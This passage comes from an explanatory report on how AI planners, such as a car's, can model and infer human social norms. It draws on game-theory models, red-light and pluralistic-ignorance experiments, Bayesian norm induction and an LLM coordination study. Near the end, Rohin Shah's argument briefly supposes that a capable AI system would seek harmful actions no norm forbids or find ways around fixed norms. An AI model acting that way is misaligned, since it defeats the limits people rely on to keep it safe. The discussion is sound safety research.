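*Norms as Equilibria* (Lahno, 2016) applies the function to a prisoner's dilemma. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Each player gets more by defecting, whatever the other does, so both defect if they care only about these payoffs.

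Now suppose that a norm requires each player to cooperate if the other does, and that k = 1 for both. A lone defector reduces the other player's payoff by 3, so his own utility falls from 5 to 2. The other player's utility also falls, from 0 to −3, because the function counts violations by either player. Cooperating is now the best reply to a cooperator, since 3 is more than 2, but defecting is still the best reply to a defector. The norm has turned the dilemma into a version of the stag hunt. With these numbers, a player will cooperate only if she thinks the other is more than 80% likely to do so. If k were below 2/3, she would defect even if she were certain that the other would cooperate.

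The function describes people who already know the norm and hold both expectations, so neither expectation appears in it. Someone who does not hold them cares only about her own payoff. Bicchieri and Sontuoso made this condition explicit in a later version, which multiplies the norm cost by 1 if the person believes that everyone else will follow some rule and by 0 otherwise.

### Fairness as a fixed taste

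Economists have another way to explain why people give up money to treat others fairly, which is to write fairness into their tastes. The most prominent model of this kind is the theory of inequity aversion that Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt published in 1999. For two people, i and j, it is

Uᵢ = xᵢ − αᵢ × max(xⱼ − xᵢ, 0) − βᵢ × max(xᵢ − xⱼ, 0)

Here xᵢ and xⱼ are the two payoffs, αᵢ is how much i dislikes having less than j, and βᵢ is how much i dislikes having more.

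The model explains behaviour that puzzled economists in the ultimatum game, where one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other either accepts the offer or leaves both with nothing. A responder who cared only about money would accept any positive amount. In experiments, proposers typically offer 40 to 50%, and responders generally reject much smaller offers. In the model, a responder with α = 1 would reject any offer below a third of the total. The model can also explain why the same people behave selfishly in competitive markets, without assuming that their preferences change.

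The model's predictions depend only on how much each player receives. In Lahno's example, a player divides money that is either his own bonus for extra work or the other player's bonus, which he has been asked to deliver. The sums and available actions are identical, so fixed values of α and β predict the same division in both cases. A modeller could fit new values for each situation, but the theory would not explain why the values differ.

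The same limitation appears in the dictator game, where one player decides how to divide a sum and the other has no say. The model predicts that the dictator will split the money equally if β is above 1/2 and keep everything if it is below 1/2. A dictator who prefers an equal split should still prefer it when the rules also allow her to take money from the other player. In experiments, however, far fewer people give anything when taking is possible. One explanation is that the extra option changes what people regard as decent behaviour, so giving nothing seems less mean when they could have taken something.

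Treating a norm as a fixed taste also ignores whether other people comply with it. Some economic models make kindness conditional on other people's kindness, but Bicchieri and Sontuoso point out that these models assume all players share a single standard of kindness. Such a model could describe one community well but fail in another where people have a different idea of fairness.

### The red light as a norm

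A norm changes the forecast in the crossing game. The pedestrian thinks the driver will yield with probability 0.9, so crossing has an expected utility of 1.6. Suppose the norm is to wait for green and her k is 1.5. If the driver yields, he loses 1 whether she crosses or waits, so crossing does him no further harm. If he drives on and she crosses, they collide and he loses 20. His expected loss from her crossing is therefore 0.1 × 20 = 2, and her expected loss from breaking the norm is 1.5 × 2 = 3.

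The utility of crossing falls to 1.6 − 3 = −1.4. With beta = 1, the probability that she crosses is exp(−1.4) / (exp(−1.4) + 1), or about 20%, compared with 83% without the norm. The norm has this effect only if she holds both expectations. If she sees other people crossing on red, or believes that nobody minds, the norm penalty disappears and the forecast returns to 83%. A camera on the car could record other people crossing but not what she thinks they approve of.

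If the norm penalty is tied to expected harm, it falls to zero when she is certain that the driver will yield, even though the parents beside her would disapprove just as much. A flat penalty of 3 that applies whenever both expectations hold may be better for predicting pedestrians. The two versions give the same forecast when she puts the chance of yielding at 0.9, but different forecasts at other values.

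### What happens when the two expectations conflict

People usually believe that others act on their own views of what one should do, which makes it hard to separate the effects of the two expectations. Bicchieri and Xiao (2009), in *Do the right thing*, separated them in a dictator game. Before choosing, some dictators learned what most participants in an earlier session had done. Others learned what most earlier participants thought one ought to do, and some learned both. The messages pointed towards either generosity or selfishness.

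Information about what others had done and information about what they approved of each influenced choices when nothing contradicted it. When the two conflicted, only the information about what others had done made a difference. Under Bicchieri's definition, dictators who learn that others approve of generosity but keep the money should not follow the norm, because they lack the empirical expectation. It is harder to explain why the example of generosity still influenced dictators who learned that others were generous but approved of selfishness, since they lacked the normative expectation. They may have been following a descriptive norm, which does not require approval. They were also playing with strangers who could not punish them, and approval may matter more among neighbours.

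Bicchieri and Chavez found in 2010 that people also evade norms when they can do so unnoticed. In their ultimatum game, the proposer could offer an equal split of $10, keep $8 and offer $2, or let a coin decide between the two. Most players believed that others considered both the equal split and the coin fair. Proposers chose the coin most often when responders would know they had done so. When responders knew about the coin but could not tell whether an $8–$2 split had come from it, that split became the most common choice. The possible payoffs were the same in both cases. But responders may be less likely to reject a low offer if they think the coin might have produced it, so some of these proposers may have chosen the $8–$2 split because they expected it to be accepted more often.

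### Measuring a norm

A social norm depends on what people think others believe, so asking them for their own opinions of an action isn't enough to measure it. In a method published in 2013, Erin Krupka and Roberto Weber asked participants to rate how socially appropriate a described action was, and paid them if their rating matched the one most other participants gave. This makes the rating a coordination game. Someone who thinks it is fine to keep all the money rather than share it, but knows that others would call this inappropriate, does best by reporting the others' view.

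Krupka and Weber asked participants to rate how appropriate different choices were in several versions of the dictator game. In one, the dictator started with all the money. In another, the players started with equal amounts, and the dictator could give or take. Leaving the other player with nothing produces the same outcome in both, but participants rated it as less appropriate when the dictator had to take the money. Different participants then played the games, and the ratings helped predict how their choices would change between versions. Theories based only on the final division of money cannot explain such changes.

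They also found that the weight people placed on appropriateness, relative to money, was fairly constant across experiments. If this holds more widely, a planner could use the same weight for norms in each new setting and measure only how appropriate each action seems there. That would be much easier than learning people's preferences again each time, but a street is very different from a dictator game, so the weight may not be the same there.

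### An experiment with a red light

Gächter, Molleman and Nosenzo (2025), in *Why people follow rules*, used a task that resembled waiting at a traffic light. Participants moved a circle across a computer screen to a traffic light and then to a finishing line. They started with 20 units of money, worth one dollar in total, and lost a unit every second. The light took 12 seconds to turn green, so waiting cost them more than half of what they could have earned. The researchers told participants that the rule was to wait for green, but also made clear that the fastest route would earn the most. Participants were alone and anonymous, their choice didn't affect anyone else's earnings, and there was no penalty for ignoring the light.

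Of the 4,970 people who played this version, 70% waited. Of another 2,762 who first had to answer questions about how much they would earn by waiting and by going, 58% waited. In a version that replaced the traffic light with a cross above a grey area, 60% waited.

To measure expectations, the researchers then asked 99 people who had not played to rate the two actions using Krupka and Weber's method. Nearly 80% called waiting very appropriate, and 90% called jumping the light somewhat or very inappropriate. Another group guessed what share of players had waited, and their median guess of 60% was close to the actual share. The rule had therefore produced both of the expectations in Bicchieri's definition, even though it was pointless.

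To see whether these expectations affected behaviour, Gächter and colleagues asked other participants what they would do at five levels of compliance or disapproval. The share who chose to wait rose from 28.5% when at most 20% of others waited to 56% when more than 80% did. Disapproval had a slightly smaller effect, raising the share from 35% when at most 20% of others disapproved of jumping the light to 56% when more than 80% did.

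These averages conceal several types of people. The table shows how individuals responded to what others did and to what others disapproved of.

| Response | As more people follow the rule | As more people disapprove of breaking it |
|---|---|---|
| Always waited | 20% | 19% |
| Never waited | 34% | 29% |
| Waited once the share was high enough | 31% | 30% |
| Followed no steady pattern | 15% | 22% |

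Only about three in ten people behaved like the pedestrian in the worked example, so a planner that gave everyone her conditional preference would overestimate how much a crowd's behaviour changes when its expectations change. A fixed utility function would describe the people who always waited and those who never did, if it included a reward for obeying the rule and the size of that reward differed between the two groups. The experiment does not show whether people need both expectations at once, because each participant considered only one of them.

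Participants were also less likely to follow the rule when they saw others break it. In a further experiment, they watched up to six other circles that repeated the movements of earlier players. When alone, 77% of participants waited. With two or more companions, a single rule-breaker reduced this by about eight percentage points. Companions who all waited made almost no difference, and 55% of participants still waited when all six companions jumped the light. Bicchieri, Gächter and colleagues (2025) also found, using another rule-following task in *Group Identity and Peer Effects in Rule‐Following*, that violations encourage more violations.

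Finally, the researchers added other kinds of reasons to wait. In a new sample, 55% waited without these added reasons. This rose to 61% when jumping the light cancelled a $1 donation to the Red Cross. Adding a 10% chance of losing all one's earnings for jumping the light made almost no further difference, but when that chance was raised to 90%, 78% waited.

Bicchieri's utility function has difficulty explaining why people followed the rule in the original version of the task. Nobody lost anything when a participant jumped the light, so the penalty for breaking the norm should have been zero and people should have followed their financial interest. A one-person task is not a mixed-motive game, so strictly speaking it falls outside her theory, but the result still favours a fixed penalty for breaking a rule over one that depends on the harm done. It is uncertain how far this extends to real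 streets, because the participants were mostly American online workers and some may have followed the rule only because an experimenter gave it.

### How mistaken beliefs keep a norm in place

If people follow a norm because of what they believe about others, the norm can survive after most of them stop agreeing with it. Bicchieri gives the example of women who dislike wearing a veil but see every other woman wearing one. Each may conclude that the others wear it out of conviction and would condemn her for taking it off. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance.

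In *Misperceived Social Norms* (2020), Leonardo Bursztyn, Alessandra González and David Yanagizawa-Drott tested whether correcting people's beliefs about others' opinions changes their behaviour. They studied 500 young married men in Riyadh, Saudi Arabia. In private, 87% agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home, but most underestimated how many others in their session agreed. The researchers told a randomly chosen half of the men the true figure. All the men then chose between a gift card and signing their wives up for a job-matching service. About 23% of the men who weren't told the figure chose the service, compared with 32% of those who were.

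Three to five months later, 16% of the wives of the informed men had applied for a job outside the home, compared with 6% of the other wives. More of them had also been to an interview, but the difference in employment was too small to be conclusive. The information changed the men's beliefs about what other men thought, without giving them any new argument about women's work, and some of them acted differently. Most still declined the service, so mistaken beliefs were only part of the reason for their reluctance.

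Expectations can also weaken a norm that people do support. In an additional test with 490 people, Gächter and colleagues found that seeing others jump the light made jumping it seem less inappropriate, although waiting seemed as appropriate as before. A few violations can therefore lower both expectations, because people see that fewer others comply and infer that fewer would object. Bicchieri suggests that norms about private behaviour may last longer because violations are hard to see, but could then collapse quickly once people discover how common violations are.

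### Committed minorities

A small group can sometimes change a convention by refusing to follow it. Damon Centola and colleagues tested this in *Experimental Evidence for Tipping Points in Social Convention* (2018) with 194 people in ten online groups. In each round, the researchers paired off the members of a group and showed them a picture of a face. Each pair earned money if both people proposed the same name for it. After a group had settled on a name, the researchers added confederates who always proposed a different one. Most of the group switched to the new name when confederates made up about 25% or more of the group, and the old name survived when they made up less.

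The process resembles Granovetter's threshold model, with the confederates as people who act regardless of what others do. In the researchers' own model, the 25% figure depends on how many past rounds people remember, so it is not a general law. The participants' only reason to prefer the old name was that others used it, and nobody disapproved of the new one, so the experiment tested a convention. A social norm might be harder to overturn, because people would also have to stop expecting others to condemn them for breaking it.

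Later work by James Andreoni, Nikos Nikiforakis and Simon Siegenthaler supports the idea of a tipping point, but one whose location depends on the stakes. In *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments* (2021), they gradually changed participants' preferences until an established choice harmed the group, while anyone who abandoned it alone was penalised. A threshold model correctly predicted whether a group would abandon the old choice in 96% of cases. Many groups stayed with it long after a change would have benefited them. This happened even when members could set the penalty themselves, because they set it too high. Most groups did change when the researchers helped them reach a common understanding of the benefits.

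To predict these changes, a planner would have needed to know how many people dissented, what a lone dissenter stood to lose, and whether people realised that others wanted a change.

### Whether a preference can capture an obligation

Lahno accepts that Bicchieri's theory combines the strengths of earlier ones, but he argues that no theory of rational choice can explain what is normative about a norm. Such theories explain actions by beliefs and preferences. A norm is a standard for what people ought to do, which is neither a belief about the facts nor a preference. Even Bicchieri's normative expectations are factual beliefs about what other people think. A pedestrian can believe she has a duty to wait without wanting to, or she can recognise no duty but want to wait because she fears being scolded. Bicchieri's theory represents both the duty and the fear as a preference for waiting.

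He adds that the theory cannot explain how conditional followers start following a norm. If everyone will follow it only when they expect others to, each person must wait for a reason to expect that others will. The problem would disappear if people knew that enough others felt bound by the norm whatever they expected others to do, but rational choice leaves out this sense of being bound.

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz's account of obligation makes the objection more precise. As Hoeft et al. (2025) explain, economists picture a person weighing all her reasons for and against an action. On Raz's view, a legal norm can simplify the decision instead of adding another reason to weigh. A pedestrian who treats a red light this way waits because it is red, without comparing the minute she would save with the disapproval she would face.

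The best defence of Bicchieri is that she offers her definition as a rational reconstruction, not as a description of how people actually deliberate. People may follow norms without thinking, as long as their behaviour would change in the predicted way if their expectations did. Lahno grants that the theory produces testable predictions. A planner can use them without settling what an obligation is, just as it can use a pedestrian's utility function without deciding whether her wishes should be granted. The red-light experiment also suggests how norms could start, since about a fifth of participants waited whatever others did or thought, and conditional followers could follow their example.

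This reply fails when the different motives lead to different behaviour. Suppose the pedestrian is late for a train, and the benefit of crossing safely rises from 4 to 6. With a norm cost of 3, the expected utility of crossing becomes 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × (−20) − 3 = 0.4, and the forecast probability that she crosses rises from 20% to 60%. But if she treats the red light as ruling out crossing, she will still wait. To predict her correctly, a planner would have to remove crossing from her options instead of attaching a cost to it.

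Both kinds of people probably exist. Gächter and colleagues found that the share of participants who waited was 12 percentage points lower when they first had to work out what waiting would cost them, so at least some people weigh a rule against their interests. But more than half of those who did the calculation still waited.

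## How a planner can infer norms and use them

The red-light forecasts assumed that the planner already knew the norm. A car in an unfamiliar town has to find out whether people there wait for green, and nobody can give it a complete list of local rules. It can learn some of them by watching. If people in a hurry stand at a kerb when they could safely cross, they may be following a rule.

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, turn this reasoning into an algorithm. They start with the Markov game, which extends the Markov decision process to several agents who share a state but have separate reward functions. They add norms that each agent believes the others may be following, and call the result a norm-augmented Markov game.

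### Norms as yes-or-no tests

In this framework, a norm is a test applied to an agent's history, meaning the states it has passed through and the actions it has taken. The test returns 0 if the history complies with the norm and 1 if it violates it. The test needs the history because the present alone often doesn't show whether an agent is complying. For example, whether a person owes a favour depends on whether she received one earlier.

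The simulations use prohibitions and obligations. A prohibition forbids actions that have a certain effect, such as moving onto a square with apples in someone else's territory. An obligation has a trigger, a required result and a deadline. For example, once more than 30% of a river is dirty, an agent in the role of cleaner must clean it within 20 steps.

Before observing anything, each agent assigns every possible norm a prior, which is the probability that all the agents together will comply with it at least 1 − ε of the time, where ε allows for occasional violations. The prior for a set of norms is the product of the priors for its members. These beliefs are empirical expectations. The framework does not separately represent the normative expectations in Bicchieri's definition, so an agent could believe in a "norm" that nobody thinks anyone ought to follow.

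The agent then subtracts the expected cost of violations from its ordinary reward. Written norm by norm, the new reward is

R′ = R − Σ P(v | h) × C(v) × v(h)

Here R is the ordinary reward for a step, h is the history including that step, and P(v | h) is the agent's belief that norm v is in force. C(v) is how much the agent minds violating v, and v(h) is the result of the test.

Suppose the pedestrian from the earlier example has just moved to town and thinks there is a 50% chance that people there wait for green. If the norm exists, breaking it lowers her utility by 3, so her expected loss is 1.5 and her expected utility from crossing falls from 1.6 to 0.1. With beta = 1, the probability that she crosses is about 52%, compared with 83% if she were sure there was no norm and 20% if she were sure there was one.

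### Planning around prohibitions and obligations

Obligations complicate planning because an agent may have to work towards a result many steps away. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan simplify the problem by giving each agent two planning modes. In one, reward-oriented planning, the agent maximises its ordinary reward minus the penalty for violating prohibitions, and ignores obligations. It might pick apples while keeping out of its neighbour's territory.

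When something triggers an obligation, the agent switches to obligation-oriented planning. Fulfilling the obligation becomes its goal and is worth 1 point, while apples are worth nothing. It still takes account of the penalties for moving and for violating prohibitions. If it has several obligations, it deals with them in the order they arose. This simplification means agents don't prepare for obligations in advance, so a cleaner may wander to the far end of the orchard just before the river gets dirty enough to need cleaning.

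An agent that is unsure which norms exist can use thresholding or sampling to decide which ones to obey. With thresholding, it obeys every norm whose probability is at least 95%. With sampling, it picks a set of norms at random according to its beliefs, obeys them for 10 or 15 steps, and then picks again. Thresholding makes behaviour steadier, while sampling leads agents to try out norms they are unsure about.

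### Learning a norm from who waits

To learn norms, an agent assumes that the others already know them and plan in the way just described. For each possible norm, it works out how likely the others' actions would be if that norm were in force, then updates its belief using Bayes' rule:

P(v | a) ∝ P(a | v) × P(v)

The noisy-rational model with beta = 1 gives the probability of an action a, using values that include the penalty for violating the norm. The simulations have 68 possible norms, which can form about 300 billion billion sets. To avoid considering them all, the agent updates its belief in each norm as if no other norm existed.

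The red light example shows how one update works. Suppose a car starts with a 5% belief in a norm of waiting for green, the same prior as in the simulations, and assumes that pedestrians expect a driver to yield with probability 0.9. A pedestrian would then wait with probability 17% without the norm and 80% with it. When the car sees someone wait, it calculates 0.05 × 0.80 = 0.040 for the norm and 0.95 × 0.17 = 0.16 against it. Its belief in the norm rises to 0.040 / (0.040 + 0.16), or 20%. The table shows how this belief changes as the car sees more people.

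| What the car sees | Belief that the norm exists |
|---|---|
| Nobody yet | 5% |
| One person waits | 20% |
| A second person waits | 55% |
| A third person waits | 85% |
| A fourth person waits | 96% |
| A fifth person crosses on red | 87% |

Four people are enough to take the car past the 95% threshold, but the calculation treats them as independent evidence. If they are standing together, three of them may only be copying the first.

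The result also depends on whether the car is right about what pedestrians expect of drivers. If pedestrians put the chance of yielding at 0.7, 96% of them would wait even without a norm, so seeing four people wait should raise the car's estimate of the probability that a norm exists only from 5% to about 6%. A car that wrongly assumes they put the chance at 0.9 would mistake their fear of drivers for respect for the rule. It would then predict that about 73% of them cross on red when no cars are coming, whereas 98% actually would.

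### What the simulated agents learned

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan tested their method in an orchard built with Melting Pot, DeepMind's collection of simulated environments. Agents earn a point for each apple they eat. Apples grow back faster when more apples are nearby, but more slowly as the river gets dirtier. Some agents therefore have to clean the river, although cleaning doesn't directly earn points.

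In the first experiment, a newcomer watched three experienced agents who followed five norms. It learned most of the norms within 300 steps, whereas methods that learn habits by trial and error can need millions. By the end, it had accepted 83% of the norms the others followed, but only 32% of the rules it had accepted were among those norms.

Some of the false rules came from coincidences. Regular cleaning kept the river from ever getting more than 55% dirty, so the newcomer never saw agents move in those conditions and concluded that they must not. It also accepted several overlapping versions of the same rule. The rule that agents clean the river at 30% dirt made a separate rule about 40% redundant, but the newcomer accepted both because it evaluated each rule separately.

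The newcomer also missed a real norm. Farmers were supposed to compensate the cleaner with apples, but they had to chase the cleaner around the orchard to do so and often failed. After 300 steps, the newcomer's average belief in this obligation was only 0.4. It could not distinguish agents who were trying to comply and failing from agents who had no such obligation. A planner watching people would often face this problem, since people also break promises they mean to keep.

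When agents followed all five norms, they collected more apples and few parts of the orchard dried out. Without norms, the dry area grew quickly.

Another experiment tested whether norms could outlast the agents that started them. Six agents lived for a limited time, and a newcomer replaced each one that died. A prohibition on eating too many apples survived even when agents lived for only 50 steps, but the obligations died out even when agents lived for 600. Newcomers could learn a role's obligations only by watching the one other agent in that role. The sampling method also contributed, because an agent might set off to clean the river, sample a new set of norms ten steps later that did not include cleaning, and turn back.

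Groups that started without norms also came to agree on some, many of them pointless, such as not moving while facing east. Agents tried out rules at random, and others who saw them comply became more confident in the rules. Everyone then kept obeying without being punished, because the agents planned to avoid violations. Mistaken beliefs can similarly sustain a norm among people, although these agents had no private opinion of the rule to conceal.

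These simulations involved no people, so they do not show that the method can predict human behaviour. The conditions were also favourable, because the experienced agents planned much as the newcomer assumed, the newcomer could see everything they did, and every agent valued apples equally. People want different things, so an observer may not know whether someone leaves an apple because of a norm or because she isn't hungry.

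### Norm inference compared with inverse reinforcement learning

Inverse reinforcement learning explains behaviour with a reward function, while norm inference explains it with an explicit rule. In *Value Alignment or Misalignment*, Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz criticised proposals to rely on inverse reinforcement learning for ethical behaviour, partly because norms have a time dimension. Kasenberg, Arnold and Scheutz (2018) followed this up by comparing the two methods in *Norms, Rewards, and the Intentional Stance*.

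They wrote norms in linear temporal logic, which extends ordinary logic with terms such as "always", "eventually" and "until". Their program searches for short rules that the observed behaviour violates much less than random behaviour would. It measures how badly a history violates a rule by counting the time steps it would have to delete to make the history comply, giving later steps less weight. The program gives no credit to a rule that nobody could break, because random behaviour would satisfy it too.

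Their example is a robot that looks after a sick person. At each step, the person has a 10% chance of giving consent and a 10% chance of withdrawing it. Once the person consents, the robot should provide care at every step until the person withdraws consent, then stop until the person consents again. The state records whether the person is giving or withdrawing consent at the current step and whether the robot provided care at the previous step, but not the person's previous signal.

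In each of 500 trials, an inverse reinforcement learning program trained on 30 demonstrations of correct behaviour and then acted on its own. In every trial, 30% to 70% of its steps were wrong. Kasenberg and colleagues concluded that no reward function based only on the present state could represent the rule, because the right action depends on what the person said earlier.

The experiment does not fully support this conclusion. The state records the robot's last action, so the robot could follow the rule by obeying any new signal and otherwise repeating that action. A reward for each combination of state and action could therefore produce the right behaviour, but the program attached rewards only to states. Nothing the robot did affected the next signal, so any reward function of this kind would favour the same action in every state. A robot that always provides care, or never does, would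 be wrong about half the time, which matches the results.

Their broader argument does not depend on this example. Designers can fix a particular case by adding the missing information to the state, but they need to know which parts of the past are relevant before the system has learned the norm. Recording everything would make the state too large to learn from, because no history would occur twice. Kasenberg and colleagues point out that norm inference lets a program learn what to remember instead. Each rule it considers determines which past events the program needs to track. This leaves open whether designers can then turn any such rule back into a reward term.

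They did not run norm inference on the care task because they expected the search for such a complex rule to take a long time. Instead, they tested it on a four-by-four grid, where agents were maximising random rewards rather than following norms. In many of the 50 trials, following the inferred rules led to almost as much reward as the agents had earned. This suggests that explicit rules can usefully summarise behaviour even when nobody is following a rule. But the two methods were not tested on the same task, so the study does not show which predicts behaviour better.

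### When the norms change

The Bayesian method in norm-augmented Markov games assumes that norms stay the same while the agent is learning. In the red-light example, a car that had seen 20 people wait would need to see about 20 cross before its belief in the norm fell below one half, and a car that had seen 200 wait would need to see more than 200 cross. If people in the town stopped waiting for green, the car could be wrong for a long time. Giving less weight to older observations would help, but the car would also forget rules it rarely sees in use.

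People can also tell a planner that a norm has changed. *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamic Social Norms* (Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus, 2025) describes a system that updates its norms in this way. Each norm records the behaviour it covers, the context in which it applies, and whether the behaviour is obligatory, optional or forbidden. Before acting, the planner checks whether the person concerned permits the action, and it treats anything that person has not permitted as forbidden.

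The main difficulty is deciding what to do when her instructions conflict. In this system, a prohibition overrides a permission in two cases:

- She stated the prohibition later, and it covers everything the permission covers.
- The prohibition covers the action in question but not everything the permission covers, in which case it is an exception and the order does not matter.

In Olson and colleagues' example, a woman called Karli tells an assistant that it may share her medical records but must not tell her husband what prescriptions she is taking. The assistant answers when her daughter asks about her health, but not when her husband asks about a particular medicine, because the prohibition is an exception to the general permission.

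The order of Karli's instructions matters. If she forbids the assistant to share her records and later says it may tell her husband about her prescriptions, the permission stands because it came after the broader prohibition. If she then repeats the prohibition, it cancels the permission. A system that only counted how often she had said yes and no could not make these distinctions.

Olson and colleagues did not test the system in an experiment. The system handles one person's wishes at a time, and although it treats an obligation as permission to act, it doesn't yet use obligations to decide what to do. If Karli told it that it must inform her children about her health, it could answer their questions but would not contact them itself. The system also doesn't predict people's behaviour. It records what Karli says she wants, but a pedestrian who stops respecting red lights doesn't tell a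 planner about the change.

### An experiment with pedestrians and vehicles

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human–AI coordination*, tested a norm-based approach with people. In their game, one player controls a pedestrian and the other a vehicle on straight paths that cross. Players can only speed up, slow down or keep the same speed. Each starts with 50 points and loses about 17 for every second spent changing speed, up to 50. The first to cross gains 50. If they collide, both lose what they had, and the pedestrian gets −150 and the vehicle −100.

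The researchers recruited 96 adults and divided them into groups of three. In each round, two people played each other while the third played a simple program, and nobody knew who their partner was. The researchers varied the starting positions and speeds to give one side or the other an advantage. The study produced 3,456 games between people, each lasting about six seconds.

Yang and colleagues sorted the games by the two players' combined score and compared the best with the worst. In the best games, one player kept a steady speed while the other accelerated through. In the worst, neither gave way and they collided. Yang and colleagues described the difference using three principles.

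The first, outcome predictability, means that it soon becomes clear who will cross first. To measure it, the researchers trained a neural network to estimate the probability that the pedestrian would go first, that the vehicle would, or that they would collide. They then calculated the entropy of these probabilities, a standard measure of uncertainty:

h = −Σ p × log₂(p)

If all three outcomes are equally likely, the entropy is about 1.58. If one has a probability of 90% and the others 5% each, it is about 0.57. The researchers added up the entropy over each game and found that a total of 5.27 roughly separated the best games from the others.

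Value alignment means that one player is assertive while the other yields. The researchers used social value orientation, an angle from psychology where 0° means caring only about oneself and 90° means caring only about the other person. In good games, the two players' angles quickly came to add up to about 90°. A lower total meant both were pushing ahead, and a higher total meant both were holding back. But the researchers calculated these angles from the players' speeds and distances travelled, so the angles measure how assertively people moved, not what they valued, since someone may slow down out of kindness or fear.

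Advantage awareness means that players recognise who is better placed to go first. The player who started closer or faster usually went first. When neither had this advantage, the vehicle went first more often, probably because it had less to lose in a collision.

### Giving the principles to language models

The researchers then gave these principles to five large language models: GPT-5.4-Mini, Llama-4-Maverick, Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. They chose small, fast models because players have little time to think. Each model received four prompts. The first was a basic description of the game, the second told the model to predict the other player's movements before acting, the third told it to prioritise avoiding collisions, and the fourth explained the three principles and how to apply them.

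The models were still too slow to play live, so each one took over from a human player for two seconds at 6,924 moments in the recorded games. The other player's recorded movements did not change in response. With the basic prompt, DeepSeek, Gemini and Llama were more likely than people to collide, but not more likely to go first. Telling the models to predict the other player made little difference to their behaviour. The risk-averse prompt made collisions less likely, but the models also went first less often than people did.

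With the norm prompt, DeepSeek, Gemini and Llama were less likely to collide than people and about as likely to go first. Doubao went first more often without colliding more often. GPT was already more cautious than people, and it gave up fewer chances to go first with the norm prompt than with the other prompts.

For a live test, the researchers trained small, fast networks to copy DeepSeek's decisions under each prompt. They recruited 24 new people, who each played 72 games with these networks while believing their partners were human. The table compares the network based on the norm prompt with the alternatives.

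| Compared with | Combined score of both players | Agent's own score |
|---|---|---|
| Basic prompt | Nearly 4 times as high | About 2.5 times as high |
| Prompt to predict the other player | 51% higher | 9% higher |
| Risk-averse prompt | 12% higher | 11% higher |
| Pairs of people | 43% higher | 24% higher |

People also scored more on average with the norm-based agent than with any of the others, so it did not do well by lowering their scores. But most of its advantage over the basic prompt did not require the three principles. The risk-averse prompt, which mainly told the model to avoid collisions, came within 12% of the norm-based agent's combined score.

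The comparison between prompts was also uneven, because the norm prompt gave the model running calculations of entropy and social value orientation, while the other prompts gave it only positions, speeds and distances. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from better information about the game. The small networks used in the live test did not receive these calculations, but they had learned from decisions the language model made using them.

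The 43% advantage over pairs of people also needs context, because participants in the original games were paid according to how their own total score ranked against other people's. They therefore had little reason to maximise a combined score. A player who let others go first to avoid wasting points might have raised the combined score but lowered her own ranking.

Yang and colleagues argue that systems cannot learn these principles just by copying people. They trained several networks to imitate the recorded players, and none matched the norm-based agent when the programs played one another. A network trained only on the best games did worse than those trained on a wider range, apparently because its training games didn't show how to recover from a bad start. Planners that learn only from examples of good behaviour may have the same weakness.

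They also trained two agents by reinforcement learning, one with rewards based on the game's score and the other with additional rewards for following the principles. The second did better, and its estimated chance of a collision fell to about 5% during training, compared with 15% for the first. But its rewards also included both players' combined score and a penalty for collision risk that was twice as large, so the three principles may not account for all of the difference.

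The main limitation for forecasting human behaviour is that Yang and colleagues derived the principles from what distinguished successful games from unsuccessful ones, so the principles describe how to coordinate well. A car's planner also needs to predict when the person in front of the car is about to coordinate badly. The neural network that estimates the outcome comes closer to such a forecast, but the researchers judged their agents by scores and collision risk, not by how accurately the agents predicted each person's next move.

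It is also unclear whether the principles are social norms. Nobody asked the participants whether the player with the advantage ought to go first, or whether they disapproved of players who didn't give way. The players may have been following something more like a convention, or just responding to the risk of losing points. On a real street, a pedestrian can also change direction, look at the driver or wave the car through, and she has much more at stake than the 150 points a player could lose.

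### Why an AI system might follow norms

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah argues more broadly for AI systems that infer and follow human norms. He expects ordinary AI research to keep making progress on systems that learn what to do, and thinks catastrophes are more likely to come from systems that haven't learned what not to do. People already rely on unwritten limits of this kind. For example, someone who hires a cleaner doesn't usually need to tell him not to break the vases.

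Shah also thinks norms may be easier to learn than values. People struggle to say what they ultimately value, but they generally manage to learn their society's norms, which shows that learning norms is possible. It is also easier to check whether a system follows familiar norms than whether it has the right values. A system could sometimes learn norms without seeing anyone act. For example, a clean carpet in a busy house suggests that people there don't walk on it in muddy shoes.

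With a system that follows norms, people could remain in charge and use it as a tool while they worked out what they wanted. He considers it plausible that this would be enough to avoid catastrophe, though the system would not necessarily bring about the best possible future.

Norms rule out some actions but don't determine which of the remaining actions an agent should take. Shah acknowledges that norm-following is not obviously an optimisation problem, which makes it hard to fit into current AI methods. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan address this by having each agent use its reward function to choose among the actions that the norms allow. Someone must still supply the reward function, and a capable system with a bad one might look for harmful actions that no norm forbids.

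Norms can also fail in new situations, because they develop around what people can do, and an AI system might be able to do much more. For instance, people encourage one another to say interesting things, which causes little trouble because nobody is interesting enough to make others neglect everything else. A machine that was far better at holding people's attention could cause serious harm while following the same norm. Shah recognises that powerful AI may change technology so quickly that norms also have to change quickly. He thinks a system with fixed norms would very likely find ways around them, but that one whose norms changed as the world did might be safe.

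Forecasts of human behaviour based on norms are also incomplete. Even when a car can predict that a pedestrian will wait for green, it can't predict from that which way she will walk when the light changes. That depends on her destination, which she may change halfway across.

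## Goals that change during a task

A pedestrian halfway across the road may remember something she left at home and turn back. A car's planner can misinterpret this as careless walking, because the noisy-rational model treats her turn as an unlikely action by someone who still wants to reach the far side. If the planner responds by lowering beta, it will spread its forecast in every direction, although she will probably walk back to the kerb as purposefully as she set out.

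Goal switching means that a person moves between distinct goals, each with its own reward function, during a single task. It differs from noise, which leaves the goal unchanged, and from habits and lasting preference changes, which continue after the task.

### Two goals behind one average

Suppose that pedestrians on a busy street put the chance that a driver will yield at 0.7. Half of them are strolling and value a safe crossing at 4, so they cross 4% of the time, the same rate as the earlier pedestrian who had just watched two drivers ignore someone. The other half are in a hurry and value a safe crossing at 10. Their expected utility from crossing is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−20) = 1, so with beta still at 1 they cross 73% of the time. If everyone stays in the same state for the whole walk, the average is about 38.5%.

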